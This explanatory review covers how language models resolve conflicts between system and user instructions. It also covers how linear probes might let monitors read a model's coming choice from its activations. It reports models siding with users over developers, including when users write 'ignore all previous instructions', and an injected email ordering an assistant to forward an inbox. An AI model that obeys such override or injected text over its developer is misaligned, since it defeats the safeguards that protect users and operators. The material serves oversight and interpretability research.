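# Readable internal signals and user-preferring behaviour in language models: what probes show and what monitors can infer

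## Conflicting instructions, activations and probes

A chat model usually receives instructions from two parties. The developer of an application built on the model writes a system message that comes before the conversation, and the user then types requests. These instructions are compatible most of the time. But a developer might require every answer in JSON, a structured format that other software can parse, while the user asks for plain prose. No single reply can satisfy both, and if the model writes prose, the software that parses its replies as JSON fails.

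Models differ widely in how they settle such conflicts, and some nearly always side with the user. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions. The small open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only about one conflict trial in ten. Yet a simple classifier could predict with high accuracy which side would win, using the model's activations just before it began to answer. One interpretation is that the model registers the developer's claim as the stronger one and obeys the user anyway. But the signal may only be a forecast of what the model is about to do, or a by-product of the prompt's wording. Auditors who use such signals need to know which interpretation the evidence supports, because a forecast of disobedience calls for a different response than a sign that the model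 is knowingly disobeying.

### The instruction hierarchy

The *instruction hierarchy* is the rule that system instructions take precedence over user instructions when the two conflict. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed it as a defence against attacks in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They argued that models often gave system messages no more priority than text from users or strangers, so a model reading an e-mail that contained an order to forward the whole inbox could obey it as if it came from the inbox's owner. They compared this to a computer on which every program runs with the operating system's full privileges. Their ranking also places third-party content, such as web pages, below user messages.

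The ranking matters only where instructions clash. If a system message sets up a car-sales assistant and the user asks for Spanish, the assistant should speak Spanish. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, put the rule formally. Let *I* be the set of instructions in the model's input, each with a privilege level ℓ. The instructions that the model should act on are

*A* = *I* \ { *i* ∈ *I* : some *j* ∈ *I* conflicts with *i*, and ℓ(*j*) > ℓ(*i*) }.

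In the JSON case, the request for prose drops out of *A* because it conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. The user's question stays in because it conflicts with nothing. The correct response therefore answers the question in JSON.

Wallace and colleagues trained the rule into GPT-3.5 Turbo. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer the whole request. The model became more resistant to attacks, including jailbreaks, which were not in the training data, but it also refused some harmless requests. Weeks later the ranking appeared in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The order there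 is platform, developer, user and tool, with "developer" replacing the earlier term "system". OpenAI has kept the principle under the name "chain of command", and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully reflect the document.

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) found a large gap between rule and behaviour. They took 100 ordinary writing tasks and six pairs of incompatible constraints, such as all capitals and all lowercase, and put one constraint in the system message and its opposite in the user message. They ran each pair in both directions, for a total of 1,200 test cases. When given one constraint at a time, the six models they tested had success rates between 74.8% and 90.8%. Under conflict, the share of responses that satisfied the system's constraint fell to between 9.6% and 45.8%, averaged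 over several prompt layouts. Adding the sentence "You must always follow this constraint" to the system message helped, but the best score with it was 63.8%.

Not all of the remaining responses in that experiment obeyed the user, because a reply that mixed the two formats counted as following neither side. The models seldom mentioned the contradiction, with rates of explicit acknowledgement from 0.1% to 20.3%, so their text gave little indication that they had registered a conflict. The conference version of *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) added that framing an instruction as coming from an authority, an expert or a majority influenced the models more than the division into system and user messages did.

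Newer models appear to do much better, though unevenly. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), of the security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on conflicts between system and user messages and found average compliance of 84.6%. GPT 5.4 scored 98.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 93.1%, while the open-weight Qwen 3 235B scored 60.4%. The difference between these figures and the older ones doesn't measure progress, because the tests differ and a refusal can count as a pass in the newer one.

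Compliance also depends heavily on circumstances. Kariyappa and Suh told Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, to answer only in English, and then had the user ask for French. The model complied 61.7% of the time when one harmless exchange separated the two instructions, and never when eight did. Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on a set of conflicts, in an extension to 2026 models of their 2025 paper *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*. They report that it scored 42.9% when it answered at once, 71.1% when it reasoned first, and 91.0% when it reasoned under an added system instruction to consider which message takes precedence. The model's weights were the same each time, so a low score need not mean that the model cannot apply the rule.

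Further training also raises compliance. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) raised GPT-5-Mini's average across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. But in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) found a type of conflict missing from earlier training sets, in which the system and user messages each instruct the model to transform the other's text. Recent small models still handle it badly. User-preferring behaviour is thus no longer typical of the strongest models in simple conflicts, but it persists in smaller models and under less favourable conditions. Smaller open-weight models are also the easiest for outside researchers to inspect internally.

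### Activations, layers and token positions

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, each vector has 4,096 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in this model. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them, so each token position carries a running sum through the layers, called the *residual stream*. The vectors computed for each token at each layer are the model's *activations*.

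Each activation is identified by its layer and token position. In models of this kind, an activation can carry information from earlier tokens but not from later ones. In the JSON example, the activations at the word "JSON" in the system message cannot reflect the user's request, because the request comes later. Activations at the last token of the prompt can draw on everything the developer and the user wrote. The model uses the top-layer activation at that position to score every token that might begin the answer, such as an opening brace or the word "The". Balp-Straffon and colleagues measured activations at this position, before the model had generated any of the answer.

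### Training a linear probe

A *linear probe* is a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of a model's activations. To train one, a researcher runs the model on many prompts, saves the activation at a chosen layer and position for each, and labels each saved vector. In the toy example below, each vector has two numbers instead of 4,096, and the label records which instruction the response followed.

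| Trial | Activation | Response followed | First number minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | system | 1 |
| B | (2, −1) | system | 3 |
| C | (3, 5) | user | −2 |
| D | (−1, 1) | user | −2 |

Neither number alone separates the two groups. The first number is 4 and 2 in the system trials, and 3 in trial C, which falls between them. Trial D's second number likewise falls between those of the system trials. A weighted sum of the two numbers does separate the groups. The average system vector is (3, 1) and the average user vector is (1, 3). Subtracting the user average from the system average gives (2, −2), which points in the same direction as the weights (1, −1). With those weights, every system trial scores above zero and every user trial scores below. The midpoint of the averages, (2, 2), scores zero, so zero is the threshold. A new activation of (5, 2) would score 3, and the probe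 would predict that the model is about to follow the system message.

Taking the difference between averages is one way to choose the weights. Logistic regression, another common method, computes a probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(**w**·**h** + *b*)</sup>)

from the activation **h**, the weights **w** and a constant *b*, and adjusts **w** and *b* step by step until the training labels come out as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights. The methods can settle on quite different weights for the same data.

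With vectors this long, a perfect fit to the training data is very weak evidence that a probe has found a real pattern. A linear classifier over 4,096 numbers can almost always reproduce any labelling of up to 4,097 examples, even a random one. Researchers therefore test probes on examples held out of training.

A good score on new examples shows only that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the label. The probe may be detecting something that merely correlates with the label, such as which pair of instructions the prompt contains. Its success also does not show that the model uses the information. Researchers test this by *steering*, which means changing the activations during generation and observing the model's behaviour.

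The choice of score matters as well, because one outcome is much more common than the other. If a model follows the system message in 10 trials out of 100, a useless classifier that always answers "user" is right 90% of the time. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on each class. This classifier gets 100% of the user trials and 0% of the system trials right, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, which is chance level for two classes.

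*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, and chance is again 0.5. If two system trials score 2 and 0.5, and three user trials score 1, −1 and −2, the system trial scores higher in five of the six system–user pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. A high AUROC means that the scores rank cases well, but an alarm based on them still needs a threshold.

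### Presence, precedence and outcome

A probe learns to predict whatever labels it is given, so what a successful probe means depends first on those labels. For the JSON conflict, at least three sets of labels are possible.

A *presence signal* is internal information that the input contains a conflict or an injected instruction. A researcher could look for one by comparing activations from prompts where the developer wants JSON and the user wants prose with activations from prompts where both want JSON. A model could carry this information without ranking the two parties.

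A *precedence signal* is information about which side should win. In the example that side is JSON, because the hierarchy puts the developer first. When a user insists on a false claim, the facts determine which side should win. To look for a precedence signal, the researcher has to swap the two formats between the messages on some trials. If JSON were always in the system message, the correct label would be the same on every trial and a probe would have nothing to learn.

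An *outcome signal* predicts which of the conflicting instructions the response will follow. Its labels come from the responses, for instance from a program that checks whether the model's text parses as JSON. Balp-Straffon and colleagues labelled their trials this way, so their probe is direct evidence of an outcome signal.

Precedence (which format should win) is easy to confuse with outcome (which format does win). If a model always obeyed the developer, the two would match, and the same probe would predict both. If it always obeyed the user, they would be opposites, and flipping the sign of a probe for one would give a probe for the other. Separating them requires some trials where the model obeys the developer and some where it obeys the user, and a model that sides with the user nine times in ten provides few of the first kind.

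Suppose the model answers in prose. If an outcome signal predicted prose, the prediction was correct and the model's internal state is consistent with its behaviour. A presence signal would show that the activations registered the conflict, which is compatible with any view, or none, about which instruction should prevail. To say that the model acted against its own resolution of the conflict, we need a precedence signal that favours JSON, together with the answer in prose. Kariyappa and Suh draw a similar distinction for models that write out their reasoning. They use the term "response realization failure" for cases where the written reasoning resolves the conflict correctly but the final response still breaks the rule. Activations contain no written verdict to consult, and a probe that recovers only which format appears in the system message gives information about the prompt's layout,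 which isn't enough to show that the model ranks one instruction above the other.

*Decoding-based monitoring* means auditing a model by reading information out of its activations. "Decoding" is used here as in neuroscience, where researchers decode a movement from brain recordings, rather than in the engineering sense of generating text token by token. A monitor that relies on an outcome signal could detect that a model is about to side with the user. It would also need a precedence signal to detect that the model is doing so against its own assessment of who should win.

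## The experiment with 41 instruction conflicts in eight models

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested how often eight open-weight models follow the system message when the user contradicts it. They also used probes to search the activations of three of these models for information about which side wins. The probes' labels come from the behavioural tests, so what an accurate probe has learned depends on how the researchers scored the responses.

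### Paired instructions and automatic checkers

Each conflict is a pair of short instructions that no single response can satisfy. Examples include all capital letters versus normal capitalisation, English versus Chinese, and beginning with "Hello" versus beginning with "Greetings". A separate task, such as explaining photosynthesis or giving tips for saving money, gives the model something to write about. All 41 pairs concern format, wording or style. None involves a secret the developer wants kept, an action with consequences outside the chat, or a request the developer wants refused.

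Because the researchers used only such constraints, they could score every response with a program. For 14 pairs, the program checks a yes-or-no condition, such as whether the whole response parses as JSON or whether it contains any emoji. For the other 27, it computes a score from 0 to 1. For example, the tense checker divides the number of past-tense verbs by the total number of past-tense and present-tense verbs. A reply with 18 past-tense and 2 present-tense verbs scores 0.9 for the instruction to write in the past tense and 0.1 for the instruction to write in the present tense.

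To turn graded scores into labels, the team tried 1,000 cut-offs for each conflict and each model, looking for one that classified responses to a single instruction correctly and fell in a gap between clusters of responses to conflicting instructions. Few labels should therefore be borderline, which helps when they are used to train a probe. But the cut-off for the same constraint can differ between models, so small differences in their compliance rates mean little.

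The researchers audited samples of responses to find mistakes in the rule-based scoring, and revised 19 of the 41 checkers over three rounds. Several checkers ignore quoted words, so a model that says it will not use the word "however" isn't counted as having used it. The last audit found no severe errors, but some gaps remain. For example, the tense checker treats any reply without past-tense verbs as present tense, so a reply entirely in the future tense passes as present.

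### Conditions A to D

The models received the instructions in four arrangements:

| Condition | System message | User message |
|---|---|---|
| A | one instruction | the task |
| B | no instruction | one instruction and the task |
| C | one instruction | the opposing instruction and the task |
| D | no instruction | both instructions and the task |

Conditions A and B test whether a model can follow each instruction when nothing contradicts it. In condition C, the two instructions conflict and one has a higher rank. Condition D keeps the contradiction but puts both instructions in the user's message, so neither has a higher rank.

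The researchers ran each pair of instructions in both directions. For example, the developer asked for JSON and the user for plain English in one trial, and they swapped requests in another. Without this swap, a model's general tendency to answer in plain English would look like obedience to whichever party had asked for it.

Condition C also varies the wording around the instructions. The system instruction appears in five styles: bare, with a demand for compliance, with a claim of absolute priority, as part of the assistant's identity, and as a safety rule whose violations will be reviewed. The user's instruction also appears in five styles: plain, with a claim that the system instructions have changed, with an appeal to helpfulness, with the order to "ignore all previous instructions", and with a personal plea. Each system style is paired with each user style, giving 25 combinations.

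Each model answered 114,800 prompts, the number that 50 tasks would produce. The 41 pairs, each in two directions, make 82 arrangements. Each arrangement has 25 versions in Condition C and one in each of the other three conditions, and 82 × 28 × 50 = 114,800. If there were 50 tasks, 102,500 of the prompts (82 × 25 × 50) are conflict trials.

Some earlier tests covered more kinds of conflict. *IHEval*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues, also ranked conversation history and tool outputs, with 3,538 examples across nine tasks. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used more controls but tested only system and user messages in a single exchange, so their design cannot detect the loss of compliance over several exchanges that Kariyappa and Suh found in Gemma-4-31B.

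### System compliance rate and System Authority Delta

The *system compliance rate* is the share of conflict trials in which the response follows the system instruction and not the user's:

*SCR* = (Condition C responses that follow only the system instruction) / (all Condition C responses).

A model that always uses normal capitalisation would have a rate of 0.5, because the test includes both directions and the model would obey the developer in one and the user in the other. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of 0.10 therefore can't come from a preference for particular formats. To side with the user that consistently, a model has to change its output when the two instructions are swapped.

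The low rate could still come from a habit of following the most recent instruction, because the user's message comes last. This is where Condition D is useful. The *System Authority Delta* compares the compliance rate with a baseline in which both instructions arrive through the same channel:

*SAD* = *SCR* − (the rate at which the model follows the same instruction in Condition D).

Suppose a model follows the system message's instruction in 30 of 100 conflict trials. When both instructions appear in one user message, it follows that same instruction in 48 of 100 trials. Its delta is 0.30 − 0.48 = −0.18, so the model is less likely to follow the instruction when it comes from the developer.

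For Gemma-4-31B, Balp-Straffon and colleagues report a delta of +0.45. No model in the study had a compliance rate above 0.96, so this model's baseline was at most 0.96 − 0.45 = 0.51. The model followed the same instructions about half the time or less when they conflicted with instructions of equal standing, and far more often when they came from the system message. A delta near zero would mean that the channel makes no difference, but the model's choices might still not be random, since it could ignore the channel and always prefer certain formats.

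The delta isolates the effect of the channel only to the extent that Conditions C and D otherwise match. The instructions must appear in the same order, or a tendency to follow the latest one will distort the comparison. The wording differs between the conditions, since Condition D uses the plain instructions while Condition C includes user messages that tell the model to disregard everything before them. To the extent that a model's compliance rate averages over those messages, a negative delta reflects their persuasive wording as well as the channel.

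### Three patterns of behaviour

Across the eight models, the system compliance rate ranged from 0.10 to 0.96. Balp-Straffon and colleagues sorted the models into three groups by their deltas. *Hierarchy-respecting* models follow an instruction more often when it comes from the developer. They include Gemma-4-31B, the much smaller Gemma-4-E4B (delta +0.19), and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. *Anti-hierarchy* models follow the system message less often than their own baseline predicts. They include Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-7B, and Llama-3.1-8B, which is the most extreme. In *no-effect* models, such as Gemma-3-27B (delta +0.02), the channel hardly matters.

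Size does not explain the grouping. Llama-3.3-70B is the largest of the eight and disregards the hierarchy, while Gemma-4-E4B, which Google built for phones and browsers, respects it. Training and message format are more likely causes. OpenAI's format guide for the gpt-oss models sets a fixed order of authority, with system and developer messages above user messages. Older Gemma models have only user and model roles, with no system role, according to Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions*. Gemma 4 introduced built-in support for the system role, according to Google's overview of that family. The developer's instruction in Condition C therefore probably reached Gemma-3-27B as part of the user's text, much as it did in Condition D. A delta near zero would be expected in that case, and it is little evidence of how the model would treat a developer it could distinguish from the user.

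Inability doesn't explain the failures either. Given only one instruction, all eight models followed it at a rate of at least 0.94. That figure is slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs for the graded constraints partly to classify these same responses correctly. It is also higher than the rates that Geng and colleagues found for single constraints, using other models and other scoring. Even so, it shows that Llama-3.1-8B can produce the required formats and follow a system message, though it stops doing so when the user objects.

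Wording affected the groups differently. Claiming absolute priority in the system message raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance rate by 0.27 over the plain wording but had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B. When the user told the models to ignore all previous instructions, both Llama models followed the user over the developer, while the hierarchy-respecting models showed no comparable drop in compliance. Qwen2.5-7B fell between the two groups.

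The models also sometimes commented on the contradiction in their replies. Gemma-3-27B did so in 34.3% of conflict trials and Gemma-4-E4B in 15.2%, while the other six ranged from 0.3% to 6.3%. These comments had little to do with whether a model prioritised the system message. Gemma-3-27B mentioned the conflict most often but gave the system message no extra weight, so a model can evidently point out a conflict without ranking the parties to it. Gemma-4-31B mentioned the conflict in only 4.1% of trials but had a delta of +0.45. The models refused in 0.1% to 6.9% of responses, with Llama-3.1-8B refusing most often.

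### Three formulas for a probe

For the probing half, the researchers saved residual-stream activations from conflict trials and labelled each with the outcome the checker had recorded. They computed probe weights in three ways. Let **μ**<sub>S</sub> be the average activation over trials where the response followed the system message, and **μ**<sub>U</sub> the average over trials where it followed the user.

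The *difference of means* is the simplest:

**w** = **μ**<sub>S</sub> − **μ**<sub>U</sub>.

It ignores how widely the activations vary within each group. The *covariance-corrected mean difference* takes this into account:

**w** = **Σ**<sup>−1</sup>(**μ**<sub>S</sub> − **μ**<sub>U</sub>).

Here **Σ** is the within-class covariance, a matrix of how the entries of an activation vary together around their own group's average. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used both formulas to find directions that separate true statements from false ones. They called the method mass-mean probing and noted that the corrected version is equivalent to linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher published in 1936.

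To see what the correction does, suppose each activation has two numbers that both rise and fall with something irrelevant to the outcome, such as task length.

| Trial | Activation | Response followed | Difference-of-means score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | system | 8 | 13 |
| 2 | (−2, −3) | system | −4 | 7 |
| 3 | (2, 3) | user | 4 | −7 |
| 4 | (−4, −3) | user | −8 | −13 |

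The group averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their difference is (2, 0), so the difference-of-means probe uses only the first number. With a threshold of zero, it misclassifies trials 2 and 3, and its balanced accuracy is 0.5. In each group, the trials deviate from their average by (3, 3) and (−3, −3), so every entry of **Σ** is 9.

Such a matrix has no inverse. The same problem arises when a researcher has fewer examples than an activation has dimensions, and Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, solve it by adding a small constant to each diagonal entry. Adding 1 here gives weights proportional to (10, −9), which classify all four trials correctly. The second number has the same average in both groups and is useless by itself, but the corrected probe uses it to subtract irrelevant variation from the first.

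In general, the corrected weights maximise the variance of the scores between the groups relative to the variance within them. Sadeghi and Becker explain that if the activations in each group follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and the two groups have the same covariance, no other way of scoring the activations gives a higher AUROC.

For *logistic regression*, let *y* be 1 for trials that followed the system and 0 for trials that followed the user, and let *p* be the probability that the probe assigns to "system". The chosen weights **w** and constant *b* minimise

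−Σ<sub>*i*</sub> [ *y*<sub>*i*</sub> log *p*<sub>*i*</sub> + (1 − *y*<sub>*i*</sub>) log(1 − *p*<sub>*i*</sub>) ] + *c*‖**w**‖².

The sum runs over the training trials and becomes large when the probe is confidently wrong. The last term penalizes large weights, and the constant *c* sets the strength of the penalty.

Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression and the corrected mean difference find the same direction when the data are unlimited and both groups have the same covariance. When examples are scarce and the groups can be perfectly separated, logistic regression with a weak penalty instead approaches the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the nearest opposing examples. That boundary can depend on a few unusual trials.

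### Probe accuracy in three models

Balp-Straffon and colleagues report the following peak balanced accuracies:

| Model | Difference of means | Logistic regression | Covariance-corrected | Where the corrected probe peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.97 | last token of the prompt |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.951 | last generated token |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.930 | first generated token |

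The methods rank in the same order in every model. The large gain from the correction, 16 points on Llama-3.1-8B, suggests that the activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the outcome, which is unsurprising given the many kinds of conflict, task and style in the data. The corrected probe and logistic regression would agree under ideal conditions, so the gap between them indicates that those conditions do not hold here.

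A model that seldom obeys the developer might follow the system in 100 of 1,000 trials and the user in the other 900. A probe that scores 0.97 and is equally accurate on both groups would correctly identify 97 of the system trials and 873 of the user trials. The experiment's probe scored 17 points above a metadata baseline, a classifier given only the conflict, direction and styles in the prompt.

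These figures are the best results across the layers the researchers examined, and taking the best of many results tends to overstate accuracy slightly. They also apply only to new trials from the same mixture of conflicts. Marks and Tegmark used the correction only when the training and test data came from the same dataset, and used the plain difference of means for other kinds of statements. A covariance matrix estimated on one mixture of prompts may not describe another, so 0.97 does not estimate how well the probe would perform on a new application's traffic.

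The results for Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b are numerically similar to the finding on Llama-3.1-8B but support it less directly, because the readings come from different moments. On Llama-3.1-8B the probe read the last token of the prompt, before the model began its response. On Qwen2.5-7B the best reading came from the last generated token. By then the activations can carry information about the whole response, which is the text the checker used to assign the label. A probe at that point may only be recognising that the reply is in JSON, so its accuracy of 0.951 does not show whether the outcome was readable in advance.

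The case of gpt-oss-20b is less clear because it depends on what the first generated token was. In the format OpenAI describes for this model, the output begins with a channel marker, normally followed by a chain of thought and then the answer. If the first generated token was that marker, the probe read the outcome before the model had written any reasoning, and the result is close in kind to the one for Llama-3.1-8B. If the experimenters supplied the opening markers themselves, the first token could already belong to the reasoning or the answer. Balp-Straffon and colleagues report that, in both models, probes trained and tested at the same position were also accurate at positions other than the peak. The signal therefore extends beyond the peak positions, but 0.951 and 0.930 are not comparable to Llama's 0.97 as forecasting accuracies.

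All three probed models are also fairly small, with 7 to about 20 billion parameters. The result may not carry over to the most obedient recent models, because they work differently in practice. The closest to these models in the study is Gemma-4-31B. In one part of *IH-Benchmark*, by McCauley and colleagues, it scored 93.5% to 100% at three levels of testing, comparable to Claude Opus 4.6's 91.9% to 98.8%. But Balp-Straffon and colleagues report only its behaviour, with no probe of its activations.

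### A forecast of the model's own behaviour

The researchers asked whether Llama-3.1-8B sides with the user because it lacks an internal signal about how the conflict will be resolved. They concluded that it has such a signal, and they describe a readable "internal arbitration signal" that coexists with user-preferring behaviour. The probe's labels rule out interpreting its result as showing that the model's activations favour the developer while its output favours the user.

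The checker labels each trial with the side that the response followed, so any disagreement between the probe and the model's behaviour is a probe error. The probe makes few such errors on Llama-3.1-8B.

The probe therefore detects an outcome signal. Because the researchers swapped the formats between the two messages, they could also use the same trials to search for a precedence signal. They would need to relabel each trial with the developer's format, regardless of what the model wrote.

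## Four interpretations of a readable signal

Balp-Straffon and colleagues conclude that the arbitration between system and user can be "readable even when it loses at the output layer". This suggests that the model represents one decision internally but acts on another. Their probe can't establish this, because its labels record what the model did. Researchers studying factual questions have long debated this idea. Four interpretations of such signals have been defended: that models have knowledge their outputs don't show, that a probe can recover information the model never uses, that the information reaches the output scores and is lost only when the model picks an answer, and that a monitor needs an accurate forecast whatever the signal means.

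### Models may know more than they show

Developers train a model on the quality of its text and leave its activations unsupervised. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, argued that the text can therefore contradict what the activations represent. A model trained to imitate people learns to repeat their misconceptions, and one trained to earn high ratings can learn errors that raters miss. Since truth is useful for many tasks, the model may still represent it internally. The argument can be extended to instructions. If users' approval shapes training, a model could learn to give users what they ask for while its activations still represent the developer's instruction as having priority.

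Burns and colleagues looked for such knowledge without telling their probe which answers were true. They wrote each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and saved the activations for both versions. From each group they subtracted the group's average, so that the final word alone could not separate them. They then trained a linear probe to give the two versions probabilities of being true, *p*<sup>+</sup> and *p*<sup>−</sup>, that minimise

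[*p*<sup>+</sup> − (1 − *p*<sup>−</sup>)]² + min(*p*<sup>+</sup>, *p*<sup>−</sup>)².

The squared bracket penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the other term penalises indecision. For the question "Are cats mammals?", probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05. An undecided 0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.25, and a contradictory 0.9 and 0.9 gives 1.45.

The team tested six models of that period, one of which had trained on some of the test data. Across the other five, the probe's average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for their bias towards one answer. In another test, the researchers placed wrongly answered questions before each new one. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on it rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The wrong answers did not mislead most of the other models, so the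 evidence that the output differed from the internal signal comes largely from UnifiedQA.

A probe trained this way finds a feature that is consistent under negation, and truth is only one such feature. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) repeats the objection that the most prominent feature left after the subtraction may not be knowledge. If every prompt included the user's opinion, agreement with the user would flip between the "Yes" and "No" versions just as truth does, and it would satisfy the same equation.

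In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used labelled answers to look for directions associated with factually correct statements, then shifted activations along them while the model was generating text. Such a shift supplies almost no facts, so if the answers improve, most of the information must already have been in the model.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was wrong. The probes worked best on the token containing the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a reply about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, the probe for Mistral-7b-instruct reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on the model's output. For Llama-3-8b-instruct the gap was smaller, with 0.83 for the probe and 0.79 for the output-based score. They also found cases where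 a probe could identify the correct answer from the activations even though the model consistently generated a wrong one.

These probes transferred poorly to tasks that required different skills, where they did no better than measures of uncertainty taken from the output. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truth, which makes it harder to claim that the output hides a single internal verdict. A later paper by Gekhman and colleagues, *Inside-Out* (2025), compared scores for candidate answers based on activations with scores based on token probabilities. It found a relative gap of 40% in favour of the activations, according to *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026).

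Much of this work uses "know" in a weak sense. Villuri and colleagues define a model as knowing something at a given layer to the degree that a linear probe can predict it from that layer. A model can meet this definition without having a belief or intending to conceal anything.

All these experiments compare the activations and the answer with the facts, so the two can disagree. The equivalent for instruction conflicts would be a signal that indicates the developer's instruction takes precedence in trials where the model follows the user's.

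### Decodable information may go unused

A probe is itself a trained model, so it may learn a task from its labels instead of finding the answer in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. A *control task* has the same inputs and the same possible labels as the real task, but the labels are random. For part-of-speech tagging, the researcher draws a random label for each word in the vocabulary and keeps it wherever the word appears:

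| Word | Sentence | Part of speech | Control label |
|---|---|---|---|
| run | They run daily | verb | adjective |
| run | The run was long | noun | adjective |
| long | The run was long | adjective | noun |

The control labels have nothing to do with grammar. A probe can reproduce them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two accuracies *selectivity*:

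selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe on ELMo, a language model from 2018, identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and scored 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8% on the same tasks, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The second probe could learn almost any labelling of words, so its accuracy on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

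Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that the control is too simple to resemble language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one label in a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task, since activations may carry what is needed to solve it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, preferred a measure that combines a probe's accuracy with its complexity. Researchers still use random labels. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes for a parity task averaged between 0.498 and 0.502, where chance is 0.5, while the real probes scored at least 0.9997.

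Balp-Straffon and colleagues ran a similar check by shuffling the labels. Their probe's accuracy fell to between 0.494 and 0.498, so its success does not come from an ability to fit noise. But shuffling trial by trial removes every pattern that could help on new trials. A closer match to Hewitt and Liang's design would give one random label to each of the 82 combinations of conflict and direction. A probe could then succeed on new trials by recognising the combination, and its score would indicate how accurate a probe can be by recognising the prompt alone. Belinkov (2021) cautions in *Probing Classifiers* that it is unclear how best to extend control tasks from single words to whole sentences.

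Even a highly selective probe does not show whether the model uses the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some models only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still read the tense of new sentences from one such model with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on the same amount of mixed-tense data. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. For a model of the same type trained on the full data, replacing these with random vectors lowered the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

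They then built an artificial task to rule out other explanations. Each input was a pair of strings, and the model had to judge whether both began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. In one version, they inserted the letter *c* at random into half the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still tell well above chance whether a string contained it. The effect was weaker in models with smaller internal vectors, which have less room for information the task doesn't require.

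Belinkov attributes the problem to the way probes are trained. Researchers train and freeze the model before training the probe separately, so the probe's score doesn't show how the model makes its predictions. Experiments that changed the activations gave mixed results. He reports that Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe to adjust a language model's activations and improved its handling of subject–verb agreement, while Elazar and colleagues (2021) found that removing properties that probes could read easily did not always hurt performance much.

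A sceptic can therefore accept every number in the conflict experiment. A prompt in which the developer wants JSON and the user wants prose leaves many traces in the activations, and some of them may play no part in the choice of format. Balp-Straffon and colleagues did not treat high accuracy as a surprise, because a model that produces both outcomes must encode the difference between them somewhere. This argument is strong for activations close to the output, but it doesn't identify which of the earlier traces affect the choice of format.

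### The information may be lost at the final choice

Villuri and colleagues argue that much of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in the logits, the scores from which the model picks its next token.

Consider a model that must answer YES or NO. Let **h** be the final activation and **u** the difference between the weights that the model uses to score the two words. The *logit margin* is

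*m* = **u**·**h**,

and the model answers YES whenever *m* is above zero. Suppose the margins are 5 and 4 on two questions where YES is correct, and 2 and 1 on two questions where NO is correct. The model answers YES every time, and its accuracy is 50%. But the margins rank the questions perfectly, and moving the threshold from 0 to 3 would make every answer correct. Villuri and colleagues found this pattern in a small model that had answered YES to every question they asked. "The knowledge is not hidden", they write. "It is mis-thresholded."

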